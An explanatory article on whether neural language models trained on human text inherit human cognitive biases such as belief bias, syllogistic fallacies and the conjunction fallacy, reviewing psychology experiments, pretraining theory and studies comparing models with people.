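# Do neural networks trained on human text inherit human cognitive biases, and how can they be taught logical inference?

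## What is a valid inference, and how do people depart from it?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people make predictable errors in reasoning. For instance, people accept poor arguments for conclusions they already hold, and they overlook evidence that could prove a rule false. Such an error is called a cognitive bias, which means a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as logic or probability theory. A network that learns from human writing might pick up the same biases, or the text might contain enough good reasoning for it to do better. Researchers test this by giving models and people the same puzzles. Most of the puzzles are decades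 old, and people were tested on them long before the models existed.

### Validity, soundness and plausibility

An argument has premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whatever the argument is about. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A single statement is plausible if it agrees with what people know or believe about the world.

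Validity and plausibility vary independently. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, illustrate all four combinations with dogs and cats:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats. |
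| Invalid | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines. |

Only the argument about labradors in the top left is sound. The one beside it is also valid, since if every canine were both a cat and a dog, some dogs would be cats. It is unsound because it has a false premise.

The bottom-left argument is misleading because every line of it is true, yet the premises give no support to the conclusion. The same form also produces "No dogs are cats, no horses are cats, so some dogs are horses," which has true premises and a false conclusion. A valid form never allows that combination. Logicians call such a case a counterexample, and one is enough to show that an argument form is invalid.

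A valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so an absurd conclusion is good reason to suspect an error in the premises or the reasoning. The error may be only in a premise, in which case the argument is still valid.

### Syllogisms and one very popular mistake

All four arguments in the table are syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises that link three terms, A, B and C, with B appearing in both. Each premise uses one of four quantifiers ("all", "some", "no", "some are not") and can put its two terms in either order. That makes eight forms for each premise and 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of premises. The conclusion relates A to C with the same choice of quantifiers and order, so there are eight candidate conclusions, plus the answer "nothing follows".

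At least one of the eight conclusions is valid for 27 of the 64 pairs, and nothing follows from the other 37 (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*). The count of 27 depends on assuming that every term has members. Modern logic treats "all unicorns are white" as true because there is no unicorn to contradict it. If there were no labradors, both premises of the top-left argument would be true for the same reason, and nothing about dogs would follow from them. Experimenters ignore this possibility, as ordinary speakers do.

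Statements with "no" or "some are" keep their meaning when their terms are swapped. For example, "no artists are bakers" means the same as "no bakers are artists". This doesn't hold for "all" or "some are not". All dogs are animals, for instance, but many animals are not dogs.

The human data that Eisape and colleagues analysed come from an online experiment that Marco Ragni and co-workers published in 2019. In it, 139 people answered each of the 64 syllogisms once, choosing among the nine options after a brief practice. The terms had no obvious connection with one another (for example, hunters, analysts and swimmers), so people's beliefs about the world were little help or hindrance. People were right about half the time on the 27 pairs of premises that have a valid conclusion.

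Usually, when a syllogism is hard, wrong answers scatter. Occasionally they pile up on a single option. Take these premises:

- No artists are bakers.
- All bakers are chemists.

Given that no artist is a baker and every baker is a chemist, most people conclude that no artist is a chemist. This inference is invalid. Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Ben. Ann is an artist and a chemist but not a baker, and Ben is a baker and a chemist but not an artist. Both premises are true, yet Ann is an artist who is a chemist. The premises place all bakers among the chemists, but they don't rule out other chemists, who may be artists.

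Ben's case also shows the right answer. Any baker must be a chemist and cannot be an artist, so some chemists are not artists. Eisape and colleagues report that only 3% of responses in the 2019 data gave this conclusion, while random guessing among the nine options would have produced it 11% of the time. People's answers to this syllogism were also among the most uniform in the experiment. A fallacy is an invalid inference that reasoners draw regularly and with confidence, and people's usual answer here is one of the clearest examples in the literature.

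### Belief bias

People make mistakes with the artists and chemists even though they have no prior opinion about the conclusion. When they do have an opinion, they make a different sort of error. A content effect is any influence of an argument's subject matter on a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form. The best known is belief bias, in which people accept an argument because its conclusion is plausible, or reject it because the conclusion is not.

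Evidence for belief bias went back to the 1920s, but much of it was weak. One rival explanation was that people wrongly swapped the terms in some premises and then reasoned correctly from the result, with familiar content affecting only which swaps they made. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ruled this out by using only "no" and "some" premises, whose terms can be swapped without changing the meaning.

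Their first experiment gave 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic four short passages in the style of a current-affairs article, each containing two premises. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. One passage was about smoking. If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is valid but hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though everyone knows this is true. The premises would still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette and other cigarettes were cheap and not addictive. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives the other two combinations, a valid argument with a believable conclusion and an invalid one with an unbelievable conclusion.

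The figures below are the percentages of people who accepted each kind of conclusion in the three experiments.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

A perfect logician would produce 100, 100, 0, 0 across each row, while someone who ignored the premises and went by belief alone would produce 100, 0, 100, 0. The students fell in between, and in the first experiment they were rather close to the belief-only pattern. The two middle columns of that row share the same pair of premises, yet students accepted the conclusion that does not follow twice as often as the one that does.

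Logic still affected people's judgements. In every experiment they accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones, and the gap was widest when the conclusion was unbelievable. Belief therefore affected judgements of invalid arguments more than judgements of valid ones. Evans and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People may accept believable conclusions without checking the logic, and check it only when a conclusion is unbelievable. They may also misunderstand what "necessarily follows" requires, and rely on belief whenever the premises leave a conclusion open. Finally, the unbelievable conclusions may have influenced judgements less than the believable ones because they were only mildly unbelievable, averaging about one point below the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

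The third experiment used stricter instructions to test whether the students had misunderstood the task. They were told to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. Two-thirds still accepted the invalid, believable conclusions.

### The four cards

Belief bias concerns arguments that someone else has put together. In Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, people have to find the relevant evidence themselves. They see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

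Only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. The D card could have another number on its back, and the 7 could have a D, so the correct answer is D and 7. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because no letter on its back could break the rule.

Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and counted the four selections that researchers have routinely recorded. In the abstract versions, 36% of those selections were D alone, 39% were D and 3, and 19% were the correct pair. These percentages leave out participants who chose other combinations. Even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract task, according to earlier work cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022).

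In another version of the task, the cards stand for people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older. The people to check are the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, who correspond to D and 7, and far more participants find them. When Richard Griggs and James Cox gave people a drinking-age version in 1982, about 75% solved it, according to the magazine Nautilus. In the meta-analysis, the correct pair rose to 64% of the recorded selections across the 80 experiments that used rules about what people may or must do.

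The improvement is large and has held up well, but familiar content does not fully explain it. In the bar, people look for someone who may be breaking a rule they take for granted, whereas with the letters and numbers they have to find out whether the rule is true. Ragni and colleagues also report a middle category of rules about everyday matters, such as which transport someone takes to which town, where people chose the correct pair only 29% of the time.

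### Linda the bank teller

The third classic error concerns probability. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement?

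It has to be the plain bank teller. For any two statements A and B,

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Because P(A and not B) cannot be negative, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If 5 in every 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, then at most 5 in 100 are feminist bank tellers. The rule holds whatever Linda is like, and whether or not being a feminist and being a bank teller are connected. Yet 85% of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

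Tversky and Kahneman were surprised by the error and tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to eliminate it. Perhaps people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They are much less likely to read it that way when they rate each statement separately, yet 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Fewer people made the error when the statement said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement (57%) or when they were asked which statement they would bet on (56%). Statistics courses helped, though 36% of graduate students who had taken several still committed the fallacy on the rating scale. Medical expertise did not help practising physicians, who broke the rule 91% of the time on average when ranking a patient's likely symptoms.

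Tversky and Kahneman favour representativeness as the explanation. People judge probability by how well the description fits a stereotype, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. When other students ranked the same statements by resemblance alone, their ranking almost exactly matched the ranking by probability. One participant, after conceding the rule, explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." There is a separate dispute about whether answers like these are errors at all.

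### Two processes

The most influential account of such results divides thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive and relies on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and analytical. On this view, people make errors when System 1 produces an attractive answer, such as a believable conclusion or a description that seems to fit, and System 2 fails to correct it.

Some of the evidence in Evans and colleagues fits well. In their second experiment, 29 of the students who explained their answers accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both. The students may have made up their reasons afterwards. The third experiment gave each student two such problems, and accepting the first conclusion barely predicted accepting the second. The conflict between logic and belief therefore seems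 to occur within each person rather than between logical and illogical people. Lampinen and colleagues add that people who took longer over the selection task did better on it, though the slower people may simply have been more careful.

### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

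Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and works through a huge collection of documents, predicting each token from the ones before. The penalty for each prediction is

−log P(actual next token | preceding tokens),

which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty. For PaLM 2, the Google family of models that Eisape and colleagues studied, the collection consisted of web pages, books, computer code, mathematics and conversations in many languages.

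A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers, until the model reliably responds to requests. Developers call the result an instruction-tuned model.

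In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying example answers. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

The way a user puts the question also matters. A model can answer a logic puzzle at once, or it can first write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought. It predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written, so it can use written steps to work out later ones, which it can't do when it answers directly. At first, users prompted models to write chains of thought with instructions such as "think step by step". Developers now also train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long chains of thought before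 they answer.

Experiments differ on all these points. Eisape and colleagues tested models straight from pretraining and prompted them to reason step by step. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, each with and without a chain of thought.

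## Why would a network trained on human text reason as people do?

Pretraining gives a simple reason to expect human errors in a language model:

1. Human writing records human inferences, including the bad ones.
2. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that writing.
3. A well-trained model therefore gives each error roughly the weight it has in the text.

By this argument, if most people who write about artists, bakers and chemists conclude that no artist is a chemist, the model will usually conclude the same. The idea persists in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), which claims that models reproduce all human cognitive biases, often in a more extreme form than people show. The argument as it stands does not explain why the biases would be more extreme, since a model that only matched the text would be exactly as biased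 as the text.

### The penalty is lowest when the model matches the text

For an ideal model, the link between training and matching is a theorem. Suppose that after some stretch of text, human writers continue with x with probability p(x), and the model gives x the probability q(x). The model's average penalty is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) and D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

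Adding the two sums confirms this, because the log p(x) terms cancel. H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is even to someone who knows all the frequencies. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. It is never negative. For any positive number u, log u ≤ u − 1, so

−D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0.

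The two sides are equal only when q(x) = p(x) for every x. Training can change q but not H(p), so the lowest possible penalty is H(p), and a model reaches it only by matching the text.

A model that is right more often than the writers gets a larger penalty. For example, 60% of writers might give the right answer to a question, and 10% might give each of four wrong answers. A model that assigns the same probabilities has an average penalty of 1.23. A model that assigns 96% to the right answer and 1% to each wrong one has an average penalty of 1.87, because its penalty is large whenever a writer gets the question wrong. Pretraining on these writers' answers would make the second model less accurate.

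Real models only approach the ideal, because a model reaches the entropy only with unlimited data and enough capacity, as Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Some current models seem to be fairly close. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the floor for one set of texts at 0.593 bits per byte. The best model tested, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, about 8% higher.

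That floor is extrapolated from the losses of released models. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the penalty alone doesn't show how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. The penalty is also an average over all kinds of text. Very few tokens complete an argument, so a model could be close to the floor overall and still match people poorly on the words that follow "therefore".

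Models also make errors that don't come from their text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining would produce errors even if the text contained none. For example, a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because a person's name doesn't reveal it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model straight from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. So to show that a model has inherited a human error, a study has to show that it makes the same mistakes people make, not just that it makes mistakes.

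The theorem also covers only pretraining. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have other objectives and can move a model away from the frequencies in human text. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these later stages reduce some errors learned from text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Other experiments compare biases before and after each stage.

### Text is not a transcript of thought

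The argument also assumes that writing records the inferences people make, but much writing has been revised. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, observes that people spent hours or days on a lot of the text on the internet. An author can notice a bad inference and delete it, whereas a participant in a reasoning experiment usually answers within a minute or two.

Laboratory error rates are therefore a poor guide to the frequency of errors in print. The 3% success rate on the artists and chemists comes from people who had little reason to check their work. People seldom write about premises like these, and when they do, it is often in a logic textbook or a psychology paper that gives the right answer and explains the wrong one. Many web pages that quote the Linda and four-card puzzles also give the solution, so a model may answer the famous versions correctly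 because it has seen the answers.

Writers also leave out most of their steps. "Socrates is human, so he will die one day" omits the premise that all humans die. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and nearly all everyday arguments are enthymemes. A model can't predict the end of that sentence from its logical form alone, because a premise is missing, so it also needs information about humans. Ordinary text therefore gives a network much more practice at completing arguments from knowledge of the world than from stated premises alone.

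Pretraining data also includes mathematics, computer code and formal proofs, where authors write out more of the steps and make fewer errors. A network is therefore trained on both good and bad reasoning, often about the same question.

### Predicting an error is different from making one

The same network can produce both a fallacy and the valid conclusion, because every probability it assigns depends on the preceding text. After "students often conclude that", the likely continuation is the fallacy, and after "but all that follows is that", it is the valid conclusion. When a question comes without such cues, the answer depends partly on the kind of document the question resembles.

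Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that predicting a writer can be much harder than being one. He was replying to people who thought that a model trained to imitate human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model would have to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a model would have to work out the result in advance to predict it well.

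To predict which mistake someone will make, a model needs an accurate picture of that person's knowledge and habits, which the person doesn't need to make the mistake. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing a character. Correctly guessing and acting out the character's errors doesn't mean she is equally prone to error. He concludes that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking the way humans do.

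Some commenters found this conclusion too strong. One replied that human brains also predict what the senses will report, and that predicting everything a person sees would be as hard as predicting everything on the internet. On this view, the claim that the model's task is harder compares perfect prediction by the model with ordinary prediction by people. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people and models are both predictors. Yudkowsky agreed that the general comparison would be false and said he had meant only to rebut the claim that human text sets a ceiling. Other commenters pointed out that the lowest possible penalty is a poor guide to what a network of realistic size will learn. For example, no language model will factor very large numbers just because the answers are somewhere in its training data.

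The narrower claim holds despite these objections. The penalty doesn't stop a network from learning to reason better than the writers, and for some texts better reasoning would lower the penalty. But a perfect predictor would still write down the popular fallacy wherever a human author probably would, and it would reproduce such mistakes more faithfully than a poor predictor. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason not to infer how a network works from the errors it produces. It isn't a reason to expect fewer errors when the prompt resembles something that an ordinary person would get wrong.

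### Scattered errors cancel and shared errors do not

How often an error appears in the output also depends on how the model picks its tokens. It can follow its probabilities exactly, or it can first exaggerate the differences between them. The usual formula is

p_T(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared before rescaling, which favours the larger ones. As T approaches 0, the model almost always picks the likeliest option.

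Suppose a model that has matched its text perfectly is asked two questions. On the first, 60% of writers are right and the rest are split evenly among four wrong answers, as before. On the second, 3% are right, 80% give the same wrong answer, and the other 17% are split evenly among seven others. The 3% comes from the problem about artists and chemists, and the other numbers are invented.

| Temperature | First question: right answer | Second question: right answer | Second question: popular wrong answer |
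|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% |

Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the writers, because it makes the model favor the most common answer. If the writers' errors are scattered, the right answer can be the most common one without being the majority's, and the model then outperforms a typical writer. But when most writers make the same error, the model makes it more consistently than people do, which is one way a model could come to exaggerate a human bias. The comparison is less exact for answers longer than a token, because the model applies the temperature to one token at a time.

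Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the more hopeful possibility with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They took about a billion human games from the chess website Lichess and trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next move from the written record. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules or which moves were good. Each model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating.

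At T = 1 such a model can't beat its sources, for a simple reason. If it matches the data, it plays like an average of the players, and an average can't exceed the best of the numbers that go into it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. They also prove that a low temperature lets the model beat every player whenever the most popular move in each position is, on average, better than the best player's choice. (Their proofs use a slightly different temperature formula that also picks the likeliest option as T approaches 0.)

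In the experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder at different moments.

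The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough. In common positions, these players agreed with one another more than players in the weaker groups did. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The voting explanation would predict the model's failure to surpass its players if that gap comes mostly from errors that 1500-rated players share. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their models only removed errors, and that they have no evidence of the models finding ideas beyond those of a human expert.

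Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with written facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places, then simulated experts writing about it. In one version, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made their own random errors about the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on the experts' writing. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

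Real errors are seldom so independent. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a vote doesn't help. They also describe how a model can outperform its sources if people write more about the subjects they know. In a second set of simulations, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, mostly in a few specialities, and tended to write about those. With enough experts who kept closely to their specialities, the model again became highly accurate. Logic might benefit in this way, because although most people get the syllogism about artists and chemists wrong, the people who write about syllogisms are disproportionately logicians. The benefit would disappear for fallacies in arguments about politics or health, which all kinds of people write about.

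All this depends on the assumption that training favors true statements only to the extent that they are more frequent in the text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested that assumption by training small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule for each type of problem produced them all. He then measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every error the method could have generated. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

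The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59% against random errors and 49% against the consistent false rule. The small shortfall from 50% mostly reflects the shorter length of the false solutions. The pattern held in models of up to 3 billion parameters. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the true one, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of cases with 60% of solutions false, and in 90% of cases with 80% false.

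In a separate test, the models slightly favored correct answers over a different false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. Krestnikov could not explain why. The models are also very small by current standards, and arithmetic is very different from everyday argument. Still, human fallacies look more like the consistent rule than like random noise. Someone who reads "all A are B" as "all B are A" will make the same sort of error on any subject, and so will other people who share the habit. In these experiments, training gave little or no protection against consistent errors of that kind.

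The inheritance argument therefore predicts only that models will inherit the errors people share. If people's wrong answers concentrate on one option, as in the Linda problem or the artists and chemists problem, a model trained on those answers should make the same mistake, unless the text is mostly by people who know better. On most hard syllogisms, people's wrong answers are scattered across the options, so the model should do better than a typical person.

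### Models and people may adapt to the same world

Lampinen and colleagues describe two possible origins for the content effects, such as belief bias, that models share with people. Models may have learned the bad inferences from text written by people who made them. Alternatively, people and models may have independently learned to rely on plausibility because it works. People mostly reason about familiar situations in which plausible conclusions are true, and models mostly predict text in which the statements are believable.

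Judging an argument partly by whether its conclusion is plausible is a useful habit. Writers usually start from premises they believe, so most of their valid arguments reach plausible conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the arguments someone meets are valid, and that 90% of the valid ones and 50% of the invalid ones have plausible conclusions. By Bayes' rule, an argument with a plausible conclusion has a 64% chance of being valid (0.45 ÷ 0.70), and one with an implausible conclusion has a 17% chance (0.05 ÷ 0.30). Someone who finds the logic hard to check can therefore judge more accurately by considering the conclusion. Belief-bias experiments deliberately remove this connection by making valid arguments with implausible conclusions as common as those with plausible ones, so the same habit produces errors.

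In an early post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one writer predicted that language models would prefer statements that are true in general to statements that follow from the premises they are given. The example was a syllogism: if all bears are green where there is always sunshine, and there is always sunshine in Novaya Zemlya, then the bears there are green. The writer expected models to do badly on it because the text they learn from describes bears as brown, black or white. This would be belief bias, and a model could learn it even if nobody had written down a bad inference about bears.

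The experiments in the post couldn't settle the matter. They used five models, the largest being the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. One question, adapted from Alexander Luria's interviews in the 1930s, asked what color bears are in Novaya Zemlya, given that bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. The models answered "white" more than half the time, and larger models did so more often. But "white" is a plausible answer and appears in the question, so a model could give it without following the logic. On the Linda problem the models usually chose whichever option came first, so their answers showed no sign of either the human error or the rule that avoids it.

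The post's test of the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think better of someone's other qualities, was more suggestive. The models tended to continue the prompt in a positive tone, and this tendency was slightly stronger in larger models. The author explained that text usually keeps the same tone from one sentence to the next, so a model lowers its penalty by doing the same. The author added that the effect in people may have an equally simple cause.

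Shared surroundings easily explain belief bias, because plausibility is usually a helpful clue. They less easily explain the mistaken inference about artists and chemists, because nobody has an opinion about whether artists are chemists. Copying could explain both errors, but only if such bad inferences are common enough in the training text.

Lampinen and colleagues propose to distinguish between the explanations by training models on different data and seeing which biases appear. Krestnikov's artificial solutions show that this is feasible on a small scale. For instance, one could train a network on text in which every inference is valid and most conclusions are true. If the network still judged arguments by the plausibility of their conclusions, it could not have copied the habit from mistakes in the text.

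## Do models make the mistakes in deduction that people make?

A model can resemble people on a reasoning test by having the same overall accuracy, finding the same problems hard, or giving the same wrong answers. Overall accuracy is the weakest evidence of a shared bias, because a model and a person who both score 50% may have failed completely different problems. Difficulty with the same problems is stronger evidence, but some problems are hard for any reasoner because there are more possibilities to check, and a model and a person who fail the same problem may still choose different wrong answers. Shared wrong answers are therefore the best sign that a model has a human bias, though they don't show whether it copied the bias from text or acquired it some other way.

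Two groups of researchers compared language models from 2022 and 2023 with people on the same kinds of deductive problem. One group tested people itself, and the other used human answers from an earlier experiment. Newer models don't make many of the errors that these models made.

### Comparisons and syllogisms

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems because models might have memorised the answers to the classic ones. They tested 985 people in the UK, who each answered one problem from each of three tasks. They also tested five models. Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2 had only been pretrained, while Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 had also been instruction-tuned. In the main experiments, the models answered without a chain of thought.

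The easiest task was to complete a comparison. For example, if seas are smaller than puddles, are puddles bigger or smaller than seas? The right answer is "bigger", even though real puddles are smaller than seas. People and models were nearly always right, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy.

The second task was to judge whether a syllogism was valid. The researchers wrote twelve sets of four arguments, each set using the same three terms. Within a set, one argument was valid with a believable conclusion, one was valid with an unbelievable conclusion, and the other two were invalid with one conclusion of each kind. People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. The statistical results that Lampinen and colleagues report give these accuracies for three of the models:

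| | Belief agrees with logic | Belief conflicts with logic |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2 (medium) | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The medium PaLM 2 scored far below that when belief and logic conflicted, so its answers mostly depended on whether the conclusion was true. Logic had more effect on the answers of people and the three stronger models, especially when a conclusion was unbelievable. They tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not these followed from the premises. Evans and his co-workers had found the same asymmetry in Plymouth students forty years earlier.

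A shared belief bias makes the same broad categories of problem hard for models and people. Lampinen and colleagues also compared individual problems of the same type. When people's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on one problem than another, the models' accuracy was about 5 points higher on average. This relationship is very unlikely to be a coincidence (t(345) = 4.98). Models were also more confident on the syllogisms that people answered faster.

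This is good evidence that models and people found the same problems hard. It shows little else about their wrong answers, because a question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer. The size of the bias also depended on how the question was asked. When Chinchilla had to pick the valid conclusion from a list instead of judging a single argument, it was far more accurate than chance and belief affected it less. Earlier experiments found that people are also less biased when they choose between a valid argument and an invalid one.

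### The selection task

The third task was Wason's four cards, with new rules. Some rules were realistic, like the drinking-age rule, for example that clients who go skydiving must have a parachute. Others were arbitrary and linked unrelated things, for example that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Each answer had to consist of exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so random guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

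People did badly, and only those who took more than about 80 seconds on realistic rules did clearly better than chance. Faster participants had an estimated accuracy of 8% on arbitrary rules and 12% on realistic ones, compared with 16% and 38% for slower participants. Offering some participants an extra £0.50 for a correct answer made little difference.

The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. The larger models were generally more accurate than people, and two of them beat chance even on arbitrary rules. People's most common error was to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3 in Wason's version. Models made this error less often than people did, but more often chose a card to which the rule does not apply, such as F.

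The comparison of wrong answers depends on how the researchers scored the models. Their main method chose the answer whose probability rose most when the question was added to the instructions. This stops a model from favoring an answer just because its wording is common. When they used raw probabilities instead, some models' errors looked more human, and the large PaLM 2 became much more accurate, scoring over 75% on every type of rule. With both methods, every model that performed better than chance was more accurate on realistic rules.

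Models and people may have this advantage for different reasons. Lampinen and colleagues also mixed up the parts of realistic rules, producing nonsense such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute." The PaLM 2 models did even better on these than on the sensible rules, whereas people did poorly. So PaLM 2 seems to have benefited from familiar words even when the rule was absurd. If so, theories that attribute the human advantage to a special ability to spot people who break social rules would not explain the models'.

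### Choosing among nine conclusions

Eisape and colleagues had models choose among the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows", as the 139 people in the 2019 experiment had done. This format reveals more about wrong answers. The researchers tested four sizes of PaLM 2 on 1,920 problems, made by combining each of the 64 pairs of premises with 30 different sets of terms. They sampled each model's step-by-step answer 30 times per problem and took the most common conclusion.

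On the 27 pairs of premises with a valid conclusion, the best model was right about 75% of the time and people about 50%. The second-largest model did slightly better than the largest. The syllogisms that were hard for PaLM 2 were a subset of those that were hard for people. For example, people were barely better than chance at concluding that some artists are not chemists from the premises that some bakers are artists and no bakers are chemists. The two larger models did much better.

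By contrast, Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, had an overall accuracy close to people's but had trouble with some syllogisms that people find easy. One was "some artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists", from which it follows that some artists are chemists. Average scores alone would have made Llama 2 look more human than PaLM 2.

PaLM 2 also shared some of people's wrong answers. All four sizes did very badly on the fallacy about artists and chemists, and the larger models did no better. To look for fallacies in general, Eisape and colleagues compared each syllogism's accuracy with the entropy of the answers, which is low when most answers are the same. Low accuracy with low entropy indicates a fallacy. The three syllogisms that showed this pattern most strongly in the human data also showed it for PaLM 2. Across all 27 syllogisms, the larger models matched people more closely.

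These results fit the prediction that models will inherit errors that people share more readily than errors that vary from person to person. PaLM 2 did well on several problems that people do badly on, but it still committed the fallacies on which people agree. Eisape and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that computer code in the training data may have taught the models to reason better than most human writing would.

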